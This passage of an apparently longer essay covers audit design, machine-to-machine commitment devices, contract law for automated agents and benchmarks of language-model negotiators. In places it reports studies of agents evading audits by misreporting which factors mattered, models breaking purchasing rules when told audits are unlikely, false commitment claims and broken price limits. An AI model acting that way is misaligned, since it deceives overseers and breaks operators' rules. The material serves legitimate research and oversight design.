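The library would do better to decide at random each day whether to check. With perfect detection, a daily chance just over 20% removes the incentive to cheat, and the library averages about 0.8 checks over four days, fewer than under the quota. It needs enough capacity for the occasional run of three or four checks. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could similarly set a frequency of inspection instead of a fixed number of inspections.

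Predictable checks may partly explain why ticket inspections in Munich lost money. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the city treasurer complained in 1997 that fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. In Avenhaus's model, the inspectors should check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the fines should then just cover the cost. Munich's checking rate was close to that share. One reason Avenhaus gives for the shortfall is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time.

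Income from fines is a poor measure of a monitor in any case. If an announced rate deters everyone, the fines bring in nothing.

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in Rajasthan, India, in which some police stations held sobriety checkpoints at the best location every time, while others rotated them among three locations. Rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, because drivers learned where they were and adapted. In the trial's registration, Banerjee et al. (2017) calculated that half the checks should take place on roads that had less drunk driving to begin with. *Neighborhood*, a summary from the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy (CEBCP), adds that two or three rotating checkpoints a week worked better than one. It also reports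 signs that daytime accidents rose, so some of the drunk driving may have moved to hours without checks.

The library also has to check for every kind of violation that an agent can profit from. If an agent can also gain $5 by labelling commercial use as private, the library needs to check about 14% of the labels too. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) points out that some auditors lack the expertise or authority to check certain targets. Spare capacity for checking labels doesn't help if the library can't check enough of the download counts.

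Checking only suspicious reports can save money, but it can fail to deter cheating when many agents share a limited number of checks. Suppose 100 agents report each day, and the library can make 20 checks and always picks reports that look wrong. An agent that cheats alone is certain to be checked and expects to lose $30. If all 100 cheat, each has only a 20% chance of being checked and expects to gain $2, so none has a reason to stop. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) therefore designs audits around the equilibrium that is worst for the operator.

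An agent can also evade checks that depend on its own reports. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied audits in which a language model states how much each factor in its input influenced its answer. The auditor then changes some of those factors to see whether the answer changes. If the auditor concentrates on the factors that the model calls important, the model can make a check on a factor less likely by calling it unimportant. A simulated agent that maximised its score hid 37% of the factors under this rule. When the auditor made 10% of its checks regardless of the report, the agent's reports were about 98% truthful.

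Such a small share was enough because the agent gained very little by hiding a factor. The library would need to check just over 25% of even the most ordinary-looking reports, since any of them could hide a $10 gain.

### How large to make the penalty

A penalty can be too small to deter cheating, however often the monitor checks. Even if the library checked every report, it would miss a fifth of violations, so cheating would be profitable with any penalty below $2.50.

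Very large penalties also have drawbacks. Blocki and colleagues describe a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records, where heavy punishment can create a fearful workplace and reduce productivity. In their model, a harsh policy harms the operator even if no one breaks the rules.

Suppose each dollar of penalty costs the library half a cent per report because it puts off honest customers. With a $40 penalty, the library spends 25 cents per report on checks and loses 20 cents from putting off honest customers, for a total of 45 cents. A $90 penalty would halve the cost of the checks but raise the total to 57.5 cents. A $15 penalty would also bring the total to 57.5 cents, because the library would have to check half of all reports. With these numbers, $40 is the best penalty.

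### False alarms

A monitor also makes mistakes about honest agents. Let a be the probability that a check wrongly flags an honest report, and suppose that the agent then suffers the full $40 penalty. Honest reporting now costs the agent 40ap on average, and the library has to check at least

0.25/(1 − a)

of the reports to deter cheating. This is 26.3% when a is 5% and 31.25% when a is 20%. Once a is above 75%, no checking rate is enough. This follows Myerson's point that a punishment deters only to the extent that it is likelier after bad behaviour than after good.

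The harm to honest agents can matter more than the extra checks. When a is 20%, honest agents lose $2.50 per report on average, and those that value the service at less than that will leave.

False alarms also make commitment more important. In Avenhaus's arms-control model, they harm both sides. If the inspector decides each time whether to verify, fully legal behaviour is not an equilibrium. It becomes one if the inspector always verifies and credibly announces how sensitive its test will be. A more sensitive test catches more violations but raises more false alarms, so the inspector does best with the least sensitive test that still deters. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) applies the same principle to inspections over time.

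### Appeals to a person

An appeal to the library's staff can correct false alarms, but it also allows the bargaining that the automated monitor prevented, because a person may believe a promise or worry about losing a customer. The violation has already happened by then, and enforcing the suspension may lose the library future business.

Whether appeals help depends on how well the reviewer can tell honest agents from cheats. The table assumes that checks wrongly flag 20% of honest reports and that every flagged agent appeals.

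| Reviewer | Checking rate needed | Honest agent's average loss per report |
|---|---|---|
| No appeals | 31.25% | $2.50 |
| Clears 90% of honest agents and 10% of cheats | 27.8% | $0.22 |
| Clears half of all agents, honest or not | 50% | $2.00 |

With an accurate reviewer, the library can check less often, and honest agents suffer almost no harm. The library has to check far more often if the reviewer gives in to half of all complaints.

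Private settlements weaken deterrence too. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a model of Maschler's in which a violator can make a side payment to avoid exposure. If an agent that the library has caught could settle for $8 instead of suffering the $40 penalty, cheating would be worth $6.40 at a checking rate of 25%. The library can limit this by deciding in advance what evidence can overturn a suspension, such as a corrected server log, and barring reviewers from accepting anything else.

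### How people and AI agents respond to announced checks

Real people do not always respond to audits as the inspection game predicts. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2023) worked with Uruguay's tax authority to send letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Information about audits made firms pay more tax, but not in the way it would if they were weighing the probability of an audit against the gain from evasion. In their 2017 working paper, Bérgolo and colleagues suggest that the letters caused fear and led firms to neglect that probability.

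An operator dealing with people might therefore deter some of them with a checking rate below the break-even point of 25%. But an agent that calculates its expected gain from cheating as 10 − 40p will cheat at 24% and stop at 26%. An agent that learns from past rounds may come to behave the same way, but only after enough checks to reveal the rate.

Language models fit neither description exactly. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required certified suppliers for large purchases, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. No fine was mentioned, so an agent that cared only about cost would have broken the rule. But when the instructions stated the rule as a command, ten of the twelve models complied every time.

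Several models complied less when they were also told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4 31B's from 100% to 48%, while five models stayed at 100%. Gemini returned to 100% when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop in compliance to a study of daycare centres, where parents were late to collect their children more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. Each result comes from at most 25 trials, so small differences between models mean little, but the drops for Gemini and Gemma are too large to be chance.

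News about enforcement also strongly affected compliance. When the instructions stated the rule less forcefully and mentioned the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time. Learning that another company had been fined raised this to 92%. Gemini's compliance rose from 12% to 80%. The news had little effect on GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model overall.

In these tests, a simulated company would have paid the fine, and the models themselves had nothing to lose. A penalty can influence a language-model agent only if the agent's training or instructions lead it to take its owner's losses into account, and the twelve models differed greatly in this respect. An operator therefore can't assume that one checking rate calculated from the inspection game will deter every model.

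The library can make the calculation easier for the agents. Zhang and colleagues tested their audit rules on five language models. When each option came with its expected payoff, the models switched almost completely between hiding factors and reporting them truthfully as the audit rule changed. They responded much less when they saw only a description of the rule. The library could therefore announce that it checks 30% of reports and that under-reporting loses $2 on average. If its penalty is too small to make cheating unprofitable, results from Okamoto and colleagues suggest that it should leave out the figures and state the rule as a command.

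## Making a deal between machines binding

Suspending an account penalizes an agent only if it will need the account again. When two machines deal with each other only once, neither can impose a penalty like that or judge whether the other will keep its side of the bargain. Their operators can instead make the deal depend on conditions a simple program can check, such as a balance or a digital signature.

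### Deposits

Suppose a shop's agent orders $200 worth of posters from a printer's agent, for delivery by Friday. Another customer might then offer more for the same press time, so that the printer would gain $30 by dropping the shop's order. To back its promise, the printer places a deposit with a payment company before the shop's agent accepts, and loses it if the posters don't arrive on time. If the payment company always finds out when the posters are late, the printer does better by keeping its promise as long as the deposit is more than $30.

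If it learns of a default only with probability d, dropping the order gains the printer 30 − dD on average, where D is the deposit. The deposit then has to be more than 30/d, which is $50 when d is 60%. Payment companies also make mistakes. If an honest printer loses its deposit with probability a, the deposit has to be more than

30/(d − a).

With d at 60% and a at 10%, that is $60. An honest printer loses about $6 per order through such mistakes, and one with 1,000 open orders has $60,000 tied up.

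The shop's agent can ask the payment company whether the deposit is there, whether the printer can withdraw it before Friday, and what would make the printer lose it. But the agent can't check how much the printer would gain by defaulting. If the other customer's offer is worth an extra $80 instead of $30, a $60 deposit is too small even if the payment company catches every default.

It also matters who receives a forfeited deposit. If the shop keeps it, the shop gains $60 by falsely reporting that the posters came late. If the money goes to a charity, the shop has no reason to lie, but a printer that defaults could pay the shop $20 to keep quiet. Schelling's house buyer had a similar problem, since the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet.

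### Escrow

Escrow protects the printer from a shop that takes the posters and never pays, a risk the printer's deposit doesn't cover. A third party holds the payment. The shop's agent sends the $200 to the escrow company. The printer's agent confirms that the money has arrived and reads the conditions for its release. The printer then ships the posters. When the escrow company receives proof of delivery, it pays the printer. If no proof arrives by the deadline, it refunds the shop.

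Neither side can now keep both the money and the posters, but the printer can still drop the order for a better offer. The shop would then get its $200 back but have no posters. A deal may therefore need both escrow and a deposit.

Proof of delivery is the weak point, because a courier's record can show that a parcel reached the shop at 3 p.m. on Thursday but not that it contained the right posters. Somebody has to inspect the posters, and the parties have to agree in advance whose inspection counts.

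### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers, that can hold money and pay it out by a fixed rule. The printer and the shop could use one in place of the payment and escrow companies. They publish the program, then the shop pays in $200 and the printer $60. On Friday evening, the program reads a courier's data feed. If the feed shows a delivery, the printer gets all $260. Otherwise, the shop gets it.

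Before paying in, each agent can check the balance and the code, including whether anyone can still change the code. Reading an AI agent's own code may not show a machine what the agent will actually run, but here the network runs the code that both sides have read.

However, the program can't check the posters directly and relies entirely on the feed. The printer's payout changes by $260 depending on what the feed reports, so a false report could be worth up to that much to the printer. The feed therefore has to be hard to corrupt for that sum. The program will also carry out a badly written rule exactly as written.

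Contracts like these can back demands as well as promises. In the example of the desk lamp, which cost the shop $60 and is worth $90 to the buyer, the buyer could publish an irrevocable contract that never pays more than $61. A shop that reads it can only accept a $1 profit or lose the sale.

The shop can prevent this with a contract that can read other contracts. Suppose the shop publishes first, and its contract sells the lamp for $89 to any buyer without a binding cap but does not sell to a buyer with one. A buyer that reads this contract gains $1 without a cap and nothing with one, so it pays $89, and the shop gets $29 of the $30 gain. A buyer that publishes first can do the same to the shop, with a contract that pays $61 but rules out a deal with any shop that penalises caps.

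Being able to write such contracts therefore gives both sides a reason to hurry, as in the commitment races described earlier. If each publishes its contract before reading the other's, there is no sale.

### Signed payment mandates

A shop selling to an AI agent needs to know that the agent's owner has authorised the purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard from Google, handles this with mandates, which are digitally signed permissions. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two. A Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy specific items, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them.

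Suppose a user wants an agent to buy a lamp for at most $80 while she is away. The purchase goes through these steps:

1. The agent drafts "open" mandates that set limits, such as the type of lamp and the $80 maximum. A trusted screen, which must run on ordinary code with no language model involved, shows them to the user and obtains her signature.
2. The agent finds a lamp, and the shop signs a checkout that fixes the item and the price.
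3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that purchase. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a short code computed from its contents, so a later change to the price would no longer match.
4. The company that holds the user's card details checks the Payment Mandate against her limits and releases a payment credential.
5. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate against its own checkout and the user's limits. Its payment processor checks that the credential is valid for this purchase.
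6. The shop and the processor issue signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

If the user is present, she approves the final checkout herself. In both cases, the specification treats the agent as a possible attacker and requires ordinary code to do all the checking. A persuasive message from the agent therefore can't get an invalid mandate through.

A valid mandate shows what the user permitted, which may differ from what she wanted. It doesn't show who the agent is, which a separate Visa protocol does, according to *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a guide from the payments company Eco. The AP2 specification forbids an agent from trying its open mandates on another purchase until it has a receipt rejecting the first, but a shop that sees only its own sale can't tell whether the agent has obeyed.

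A mandate also doesn't ensure that the lamp arrives. *draft-stone-vcap-ap2-binding-00*, a proposal to add an escrow service to AP2, points out that the protocol lets a payment wait for confirmation of delivery but doesn't define what counts as confirmation or how to verify it. The AP2 specification also leaves the procedure for resolving disputes to others.

A mandate with a low limit is a weak commitment in bargaining, even though the agent can't exceed it. AP2's checks take place after the shop has signed a price, which is too late to lower it. The agent could show the mandate earlier, but a shop that sees an $80 limit knows it can charge $80. The limit also doesn't bind the user, who can sign a new mandate with a higher one.

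Google announced AP2 in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*. Version 0.2 added support for purchases made while the user is absent. The unofficial guide agentpaymentsprotocol.eu (2026), updated in May, describes an effort involving Visa to develop common standards from AP2 and a similar Mastercard framework. It lists cards, stablecoins and real-time bank transfers as supported, but AP2's own overview says the initial version supports cards, with bank transfers and digital currencies planned.

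### How machines form a contract

These devices work without a court as long as the money is already held by the right party. When it isn't, or when a machine does something its operator never intended, the parties need to know whether they have a legally binding contract.

In the United States, the main rule comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's version, *Section 14*, two "electronic agents" (automated programs) can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The Act's drafters reasoned that the necessary intention comes from programming the machine and putting it to use.

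The Act gives people some protection from their own mistakes, but not from mistakes made by their AI agents. Someone who orders 1,000 items instead of 100 from an automated seller can cancel if the system gave her no chance to correct the error. She must report it promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them.

A different provision may help when both sides are machines. If their operators agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one operator followed it, that operator can cancel an erroneous order that the other would have caught by following the procedure. Otherwise, the ordinary law of mistake applies.

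In 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts model rules for trade, completed a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact as their own law. The text and guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) cover both deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and systems that don't. Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it, because its terms are in computer code or because it relies on changing data. The last two points support the validity of smart contracts that read a data feed.

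Under the Model Law, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't, the law attributes them to the person who uses the system to carry them out, even if the result was unexpected. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The system has no legal personality, so an operator can't shift responsibility for a bad deal to its bot.

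One article covers unexpected actions by automated systems. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, one side can't rely on an action by the other's system if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the side relying on it knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The article leaves other remedies in place, including trading-platform rules that reverse erroneous trades. Each country can decide whether to include the article, because some drafters thought it unnecessary, or even harmful if it interfered with national contract law.

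### Quoine v B2C2

The leading case on a bad bargain between two programs is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was its main market-maker, keeping offers to buy and sell on the books so that others could trade. Quoine's program set those offers using prices from other exchanges. B2C2, a trading firm, used a deterministic program written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen.

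Boonen's program based its prices on existing offers. In case there were too few, he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its market-making program to match. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped making new offers, and the existing ones dwindled over the next six days. The exchange's software then wrongly calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price.

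B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades, at roughly 250 times the market rate. Boonen saw the trades the next morning and sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was irreversible. Quoine had a risk statement on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts found that this was not part of its agreement with B2C2. Quoine therefore had to argue that the trades were invalid because its customers had made a mistake and B2C2 had taken advantage of the mistake.

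In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side only should have known, provided that side behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when the programs made them, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted and at what time.

Four of the five judges held that for deterministic programs, the relevant knowledge is the programmer's. They asked whether, when he wrote the program, Boonen knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to profit from that. The relevant period runs until the programs make the contract, so it would also have counted if he had learned of the fault on 18 April and left his program running to exploit it.

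The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that Boonen had no such knowledge. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he thought such trades unlikely. He could have foreseen these trades only by predicting the whole chain of failures at Quoine. The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades.

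Quoine had proposed asking what the traders would have agreed to if they had met in person. The majority called this artificial, because the traders had chosen to trade through programs without reserving a right to review the results. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract, though it lost its claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin in trust for it.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have set the trades aside. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and Boonen's email showed that he had seen it himself. Quoine could reverse the trades without harming third parties, because none had relied on them.

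The majority said the email showed only what Boonen knew after the trades, and that his surprise suggested he hadn't planned to exploit a breakdown. Mance also relied on it, arguing that it was absurd for Boonen to keep a windfall he had immediately recognised as an error. He also objected that the majority's test is nearly impossible to meet, since a programmer almost never knows in advance that every trade at a certain price will be a mistake. The majority replied that the programmer needs to foresee only the type of mistake.

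Mance's test handles obvious errors better, but it gives traders less certainty. A price 250 times the market rate is plainly a mistake, while a price 30% above it might be a mistake or might reflect a sudden shortage. Under the majority's approach, an exchange that wants protection has to write a cancellation rule into its terms, which Quoine had not done.

### Exploiting a predictable machine

Two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, independently worked out how the trading program of the American broker Timber Hill set its prices, and set out to profit from it. As TradeWinds reported, the program didn't distinguish between large and small trades. The men could push its price up by buying smaller and smaller lots of rarely traded shares, then sell their shares at the higher price. They made about $50,000.

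A court convicted them of market manipulation in 2010 and gave them suspended prison sentences. According to Information Age, Larsen told a newspaper he hadn't set out to "trick the robot". He said anyone who traded against it a few times could see how it behaved. AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing* reports that two expert witnesses called such trading common market practice.

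Norway's Supreme Court cleared both men in *HR-2012-00919-A* (Norges Høyesterett, 2012). The vote was three to two, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*, and the court found that the men had acted in full transparency.

A human dealer might have taken a series of purchases as a sign that the shares were worth more. Timber Hill's program raised its price without making any inference about their value, so it is hard to say that the traders misled it. An agent that tests a seller's program with a few low bids, as in the projector example, does something similar.

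The acquittal is weaker support for an agent that lies, because the traders made real purchases openly. An agent that falsely tells a sales bot that another shop charges $50 has made a false statement to the bot's operator, whether or not the bot can believe anything. The decision was also narrow and applied one country's securities law, so it is a poor guide to how other courts would treat either tactic.

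### What remains unclear for language-model agents

The majority in Quoine relied on both programs having done exactly what their programmers told them to do. A language-model agent may give different answers to the same message, and nobody writes the rule that leads to a particular offer. The company that trained the model, the firm that wrote its instructions and the user who gave it a task all influence the result, but possibly none of them considered the deal itself. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for machines that could be said to have a mind of their own.

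Suppose a shop tells a language-model agent to sell a projector for no less than $60, and after a confused exchange the agent accepts $1 from a buyer's agent. Under the American Act, the two agents can form a contract, and the law of mistake would govern the error. If a court extended the Quoine majority's test to language models, the result would depend on what the people behind the buyer's agent had told it to do. They would have a good case if they had asked only for a cheap projector, but a much weaker one if they had told it to send $1 bids to hundreds of bots in the hope that one would malfunction. Under Mance's test, the shop would probably win in both cases, because any reasonable buyer would recognise the mistake.

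The Model Law's optional article would also help the shop, but only if the shop could not reasonably have expected the sale. That may become harder to argue as more operators learn that language models sometimes ignore instructions, particularly if a few lines of ordinary code could have enforced the $60 minimum.

The buyer's agent might have written in its log, before accepting, that $1 must be an error. Boonen's program left no such record. A court could treat the remark as showing what the buyer should have known, or decide that only what a person knew matters. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when a machine acts for it, but left the question to judges.

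Operators can settle some of this by agreement. The European Law Institute adopted model rules in 2025 for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), would provide standard terms for deals between businesses, but the May 2026 version was a working draft that the institute had not approved. Until such terms are in common use, two operators could write their own. They could agree, for example, that either has 24 hours to cancel any sale at less than half the list price. The projector shop could then undo the $1 sale without proving what anyone knew.

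## Testing how well an AI agent bargains

A shop might tell its agent to sell a projector for at least $60. Before any customer deals with the agent, the shop can find out whether it would ever accept $1 by running it against scripted buyers thousands of times. Because the shop wrote the scripts, it can also calculate the best result any agent could have got from each buyer.

A test like this should produce at least four scores: the share of the attainable gain the agent captures, how often it breaks its limits, how often it makes false statements, and whether it changes strategy when the counterparty's rule changes.

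### Scoring three agents against four sellers

The impatient buyer from the earlier example values a projector at $120 and keeps 90% of its surplus with each round of delay. Four test sellers open at $100 and will go down to $60. Three lower the price on a fixed schedule over ten rounds, and the fourth matches the buyer's concessions dollar for dollar. The table gives the most that a buyer can get from each seller and the share of that maximum that three agents capture.

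| Seller | Best possible result | Agent buys at once | Agent repeats a low bid, then buys in round 4 | Agent opens at $20, then bids $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $23.62 | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Boulware, β = 0.5 | $20.92 | 96% | 83% | 100% |
| Conceder, β = 2 | $30.69 | 65% | 97% | 100% |
| Copies concessions | $54.00 | 37% | 24% | 100% |
| Average | | 71% | 76% | 100% |

The third agent's $60 bid also tests which formula the seller is using. The copying seller accepts it. The other three refuse, but by then they are asking $96, $99.60 and $87.35, so the agent can tell them apart and buy in the best round. This works only because the agent knows the price range and the deadline. When an agent lacks that information, or the prices include random noise, the tester should compare the agent with the best policy for a buyer who has the same information.

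An average score can hide a serious weakness. The agent that buys in round 4 scores 76% overall, but against the copying seller it gets less than a quarter of what that seller would have given it.

To test whether an agent adapts, the tester could let it buy five projectors from the straight-line seller and then switch the seller to the Boulware formula without warning. If the agent keeps buying in round 4, its score drops from 100% to 83%. If it notices that the price in round 1 is $99.60 instead of $96, it can wait until round 10 and still get the full $20.92. The tester should also try the opposite, changing the seller's messages while keeping its formula. A clock program that starts calling every price final will still lower its prices, so the agent should carry on as before. Some test sellers should also have a floor above $120, because an agent that never walks away will eventually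 overpay.

The machines that played Chicken earlier can test how an agent uses commitments. This test leaves out the machine that keeps a record, because the best result against it depends on the length of the game. Against the other four, an agent can get at most 1 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 16. An agent that always binds itself to insist but never says so gets 10. One that always sends the word "committed" without binding itself gets 12, and its message is false every time. An agent that binds itself and truthfully says so would get 15. A single payoff score would rank the lying agent above the silent one without showing that an honest agent could have done better than both.

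### Language models against a simulated negotiator

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a test along these lines for language models. The counterparty is a program that draws a reservation value, a level of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) before each negotiation. Formulas then determine how likely it is to accept an offer and how far it moves towards its reservation value. It never accepts anything worse than that value. A language model puts each move into words only after the program has chosen it, so a message may hint at the program's stance but can't change its price.

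Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. In a third of them, no price would have suited both sides. For comparison, the researchers ran three simple programs that conceded 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their own limit with each offer. The table shows some of the results.

| Agent | Deals reached when a deal was possible | Share of the gain from trade | Negotiations with a serious rule violation |
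|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.1% | 1.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 0.1% |
| Program conceding 30% | 99.9% | 38.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 0% |

The deal rate is a poor measure of skill here, since Doubao closed almost every deal it could but got much less out of them than Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did worse than all three simple programs. Almost every model avoided agreeing when no deal made sense. But GLM-5.1, which bargained about as well as Opus 4.6, sometimes broke its price limit or another rule, and an operator might reasonably prefer a weaker bargainer that never breaks the rules.

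The best models earned only about three quarters of what a computed reference policy would have earned. In a version with costs and resale prices, Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 over 192 scenarios, while the best simple program earned $48,776.

### Telling the agent about its opponent

A poor score can mean that the agent misjudged its counterparty, or that it judged correctly and then bargained badly. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes by first giving models the exact odds on the counterparty's hidden characteristics, based on everything that had happened so far, and then telling them what the characteristics were.

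Telling Claude Opus 4.7 the exact odds of facing each opponent closed only 1% of its gap to the reference policy, while telling it which opponent it faced closed the whole gap and more. A fully informed model can beat the reference because the reference is an approximation. Opus 4.7 could apparently use facts about its opponent but not probabilities. GPT-4o-mini had a much larger gap, and almost all of it remained even when the model knew exactly which opponent it faced, so better guesses about the opponent would have helped it little. Opus 4.6 fell in between, with 18% of its gap due to poor inference, 53% to the remaining uncertainty and 29% to poor play with full information.

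These results suggest that an operator using a model like Opus 4.7 might gain more by looking up what a seller's program charged last month than by asking the model to reason harder about probabilities. For a model like GPT-4o-mini, it would make more sense to let ordinary code choose the bids.

The models also reacted too much to tone. All 13 captured less of the gain when the counterparty's messages contained useful hints about its stance than when they were bland. The losses ranged from about 1 to 6 percentage points, and for nine models they were too large to put down to chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models conceding too much in response to friendly messages and playing worse under pressure. An agent that reacts this way would lose money when bargaining with a simple pricing program that has a chatty interface.

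Removing the messages and passing on only the prices may not be an effective remedy for every model. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that limiting two language models to exchanging numbers shifted the split of the gain in different directions, depending on which company had made the models.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with price data for 831 Amazon products, and the ranking of the eleven models barely changed. The loss from attending to tone shrank, possibly because a product's usual price gave the models a more reliable reference point. But the counterparty used the same formulas in both versions, so the repetition shows only that the ranking holds when prices change, not that it would hold with real sellers. A seller that copies concessions might produce a different ranking. The main measures also leave out false statements, and the agent can only offer, accept or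 reject, so it has no way to bind itself.

### When the opponent's rule changes

Repeated games also provide evidence of how well models adapt. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament in which language models faced 240 classical strategies. The models did at least as well as the best of those strategies, including tit for tat. When an opponent switched strategy partway through, the models detected the change within a few rounds and adjusted their play, though they adapted less well than people did.

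In the prisoner's dilemma, it is fairly easy to notice that the other player has changed strategy, because each round reveals one of two moves. A seller that switches from a straight-line schedule to a Boulware schedule changes its first price by only $3.60, so a model that notices a change in the prisoner's dilemma may still miss this one.

Another advantage of testing with fixed opponents is that every model faces exactly the same behaviour. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses such opponents for this reason in several kinds of game, including bargaining. It found that the models had become more alike in competitive play but still differed in how much they cooperated. A model's results in a haggling test may therefore be a poor guide to how it would behave in a long relationship with a supplier.

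Tests can also vary what an agent knows by giving it a short list of possible opponents. In the repeated games in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), the model is given the payoffs for two types of opponent but isn't told which type it is playing. If an opponent of the first type always chooses action A, the model gets 8.5 points a round from action B and only 3.7 from action A, so its moves soon show whether it has understood. The researchers attribute poor play to models failing to connect what they observe, what they believe and what they do, much as Zhang and colleagues found in haggling.

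People treat a machine differently once they believe it follows fixed rules. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), participants who thought they were playing the prisoner's dilemma against a rule-based program said they would betray it early to find out how it punished betrayal. When they thought the opponent was a person, most aimed for lasting cooperation. The early betrayal is an experiment, like the $60 bid for the projector. A tester can look for such experiments in an agent's log, even in runs where they didn't help the agent.

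Language models seem able to track an opponent. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), researchers fitted programs to the choices of people and of language models in repeated games, and both programs included a component that represents the opponent. However, according to *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), small changes in how a prompt describes a game can alter a model's decisions unpredictably. Testers should therefore run an agent against each scripted opponent with several versions of the instructions before concluding that the agent can or can't adapt.

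### Language models in a market of programs

An agent that does well in one-on-one bargaining may still do badly in a market. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in which every shipper bargained with every carrier at once, with six turns for each side. A matching procedure then paired shippers with carriers. Shippers preferred the carriers that charged least, and carriers preferred the shippers that paid most, so an agent could agree on a good price and still lose the business to a rival.

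The researchers entered nine negotiating programs, some with hand-written rules and others that searched ahead or had learned from experience. One that had learned only from isolated negotiations beat all eight rival carrier programs when carriers were scarce, but when shippers were scarce, its share of successful matches fell from 62% to 16%, a drop that tests against single opponents would not have shown.

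Nine language models then entered the same market. They did significantly worse than the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. Llama 3.3, the largest of Meta's models in the test, made the highest average profit of any shipper, but its lead was too small to rule out luck. DeepSeek-R1 matched only 2.5% of the time because it often took longer than the permitted 90 seconds to reply on the researchers' single-GPU workstation. Its low match rate shows operators how much slow replies can hurt an agent, but is almost no evidence of how well DeepSeek-R1 bargains.

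The 32 losses are weaker evidence against language models in general than they seem. The models had at most 72 billion parameters, the prices were synthetic, and the researchers, who work at a freight-technology company's laboratory, had built the winning programs specifically for this market. A business with one well-defined kind of negotiation may well be better off with a specialised program, but a business that negotiates over something different every day can't build a program for each negotiation.

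### Broken limits and false statements

Testers who measure only how often agents reach a deal can choose the wrong setting, because agents may accept deals they should refuse. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate projects and gave each agent a private minimum score below which it should refuse. When GPT-5.4-Mini agents answered without reasoning first, they reached a deal in 99.5% of games, but the rate of deals in which an agent accepted less than its minimum was 67.8%. With reasoning switched on, the deal rate was 95.5% and the rate of below-minimum deals was 14.7%.

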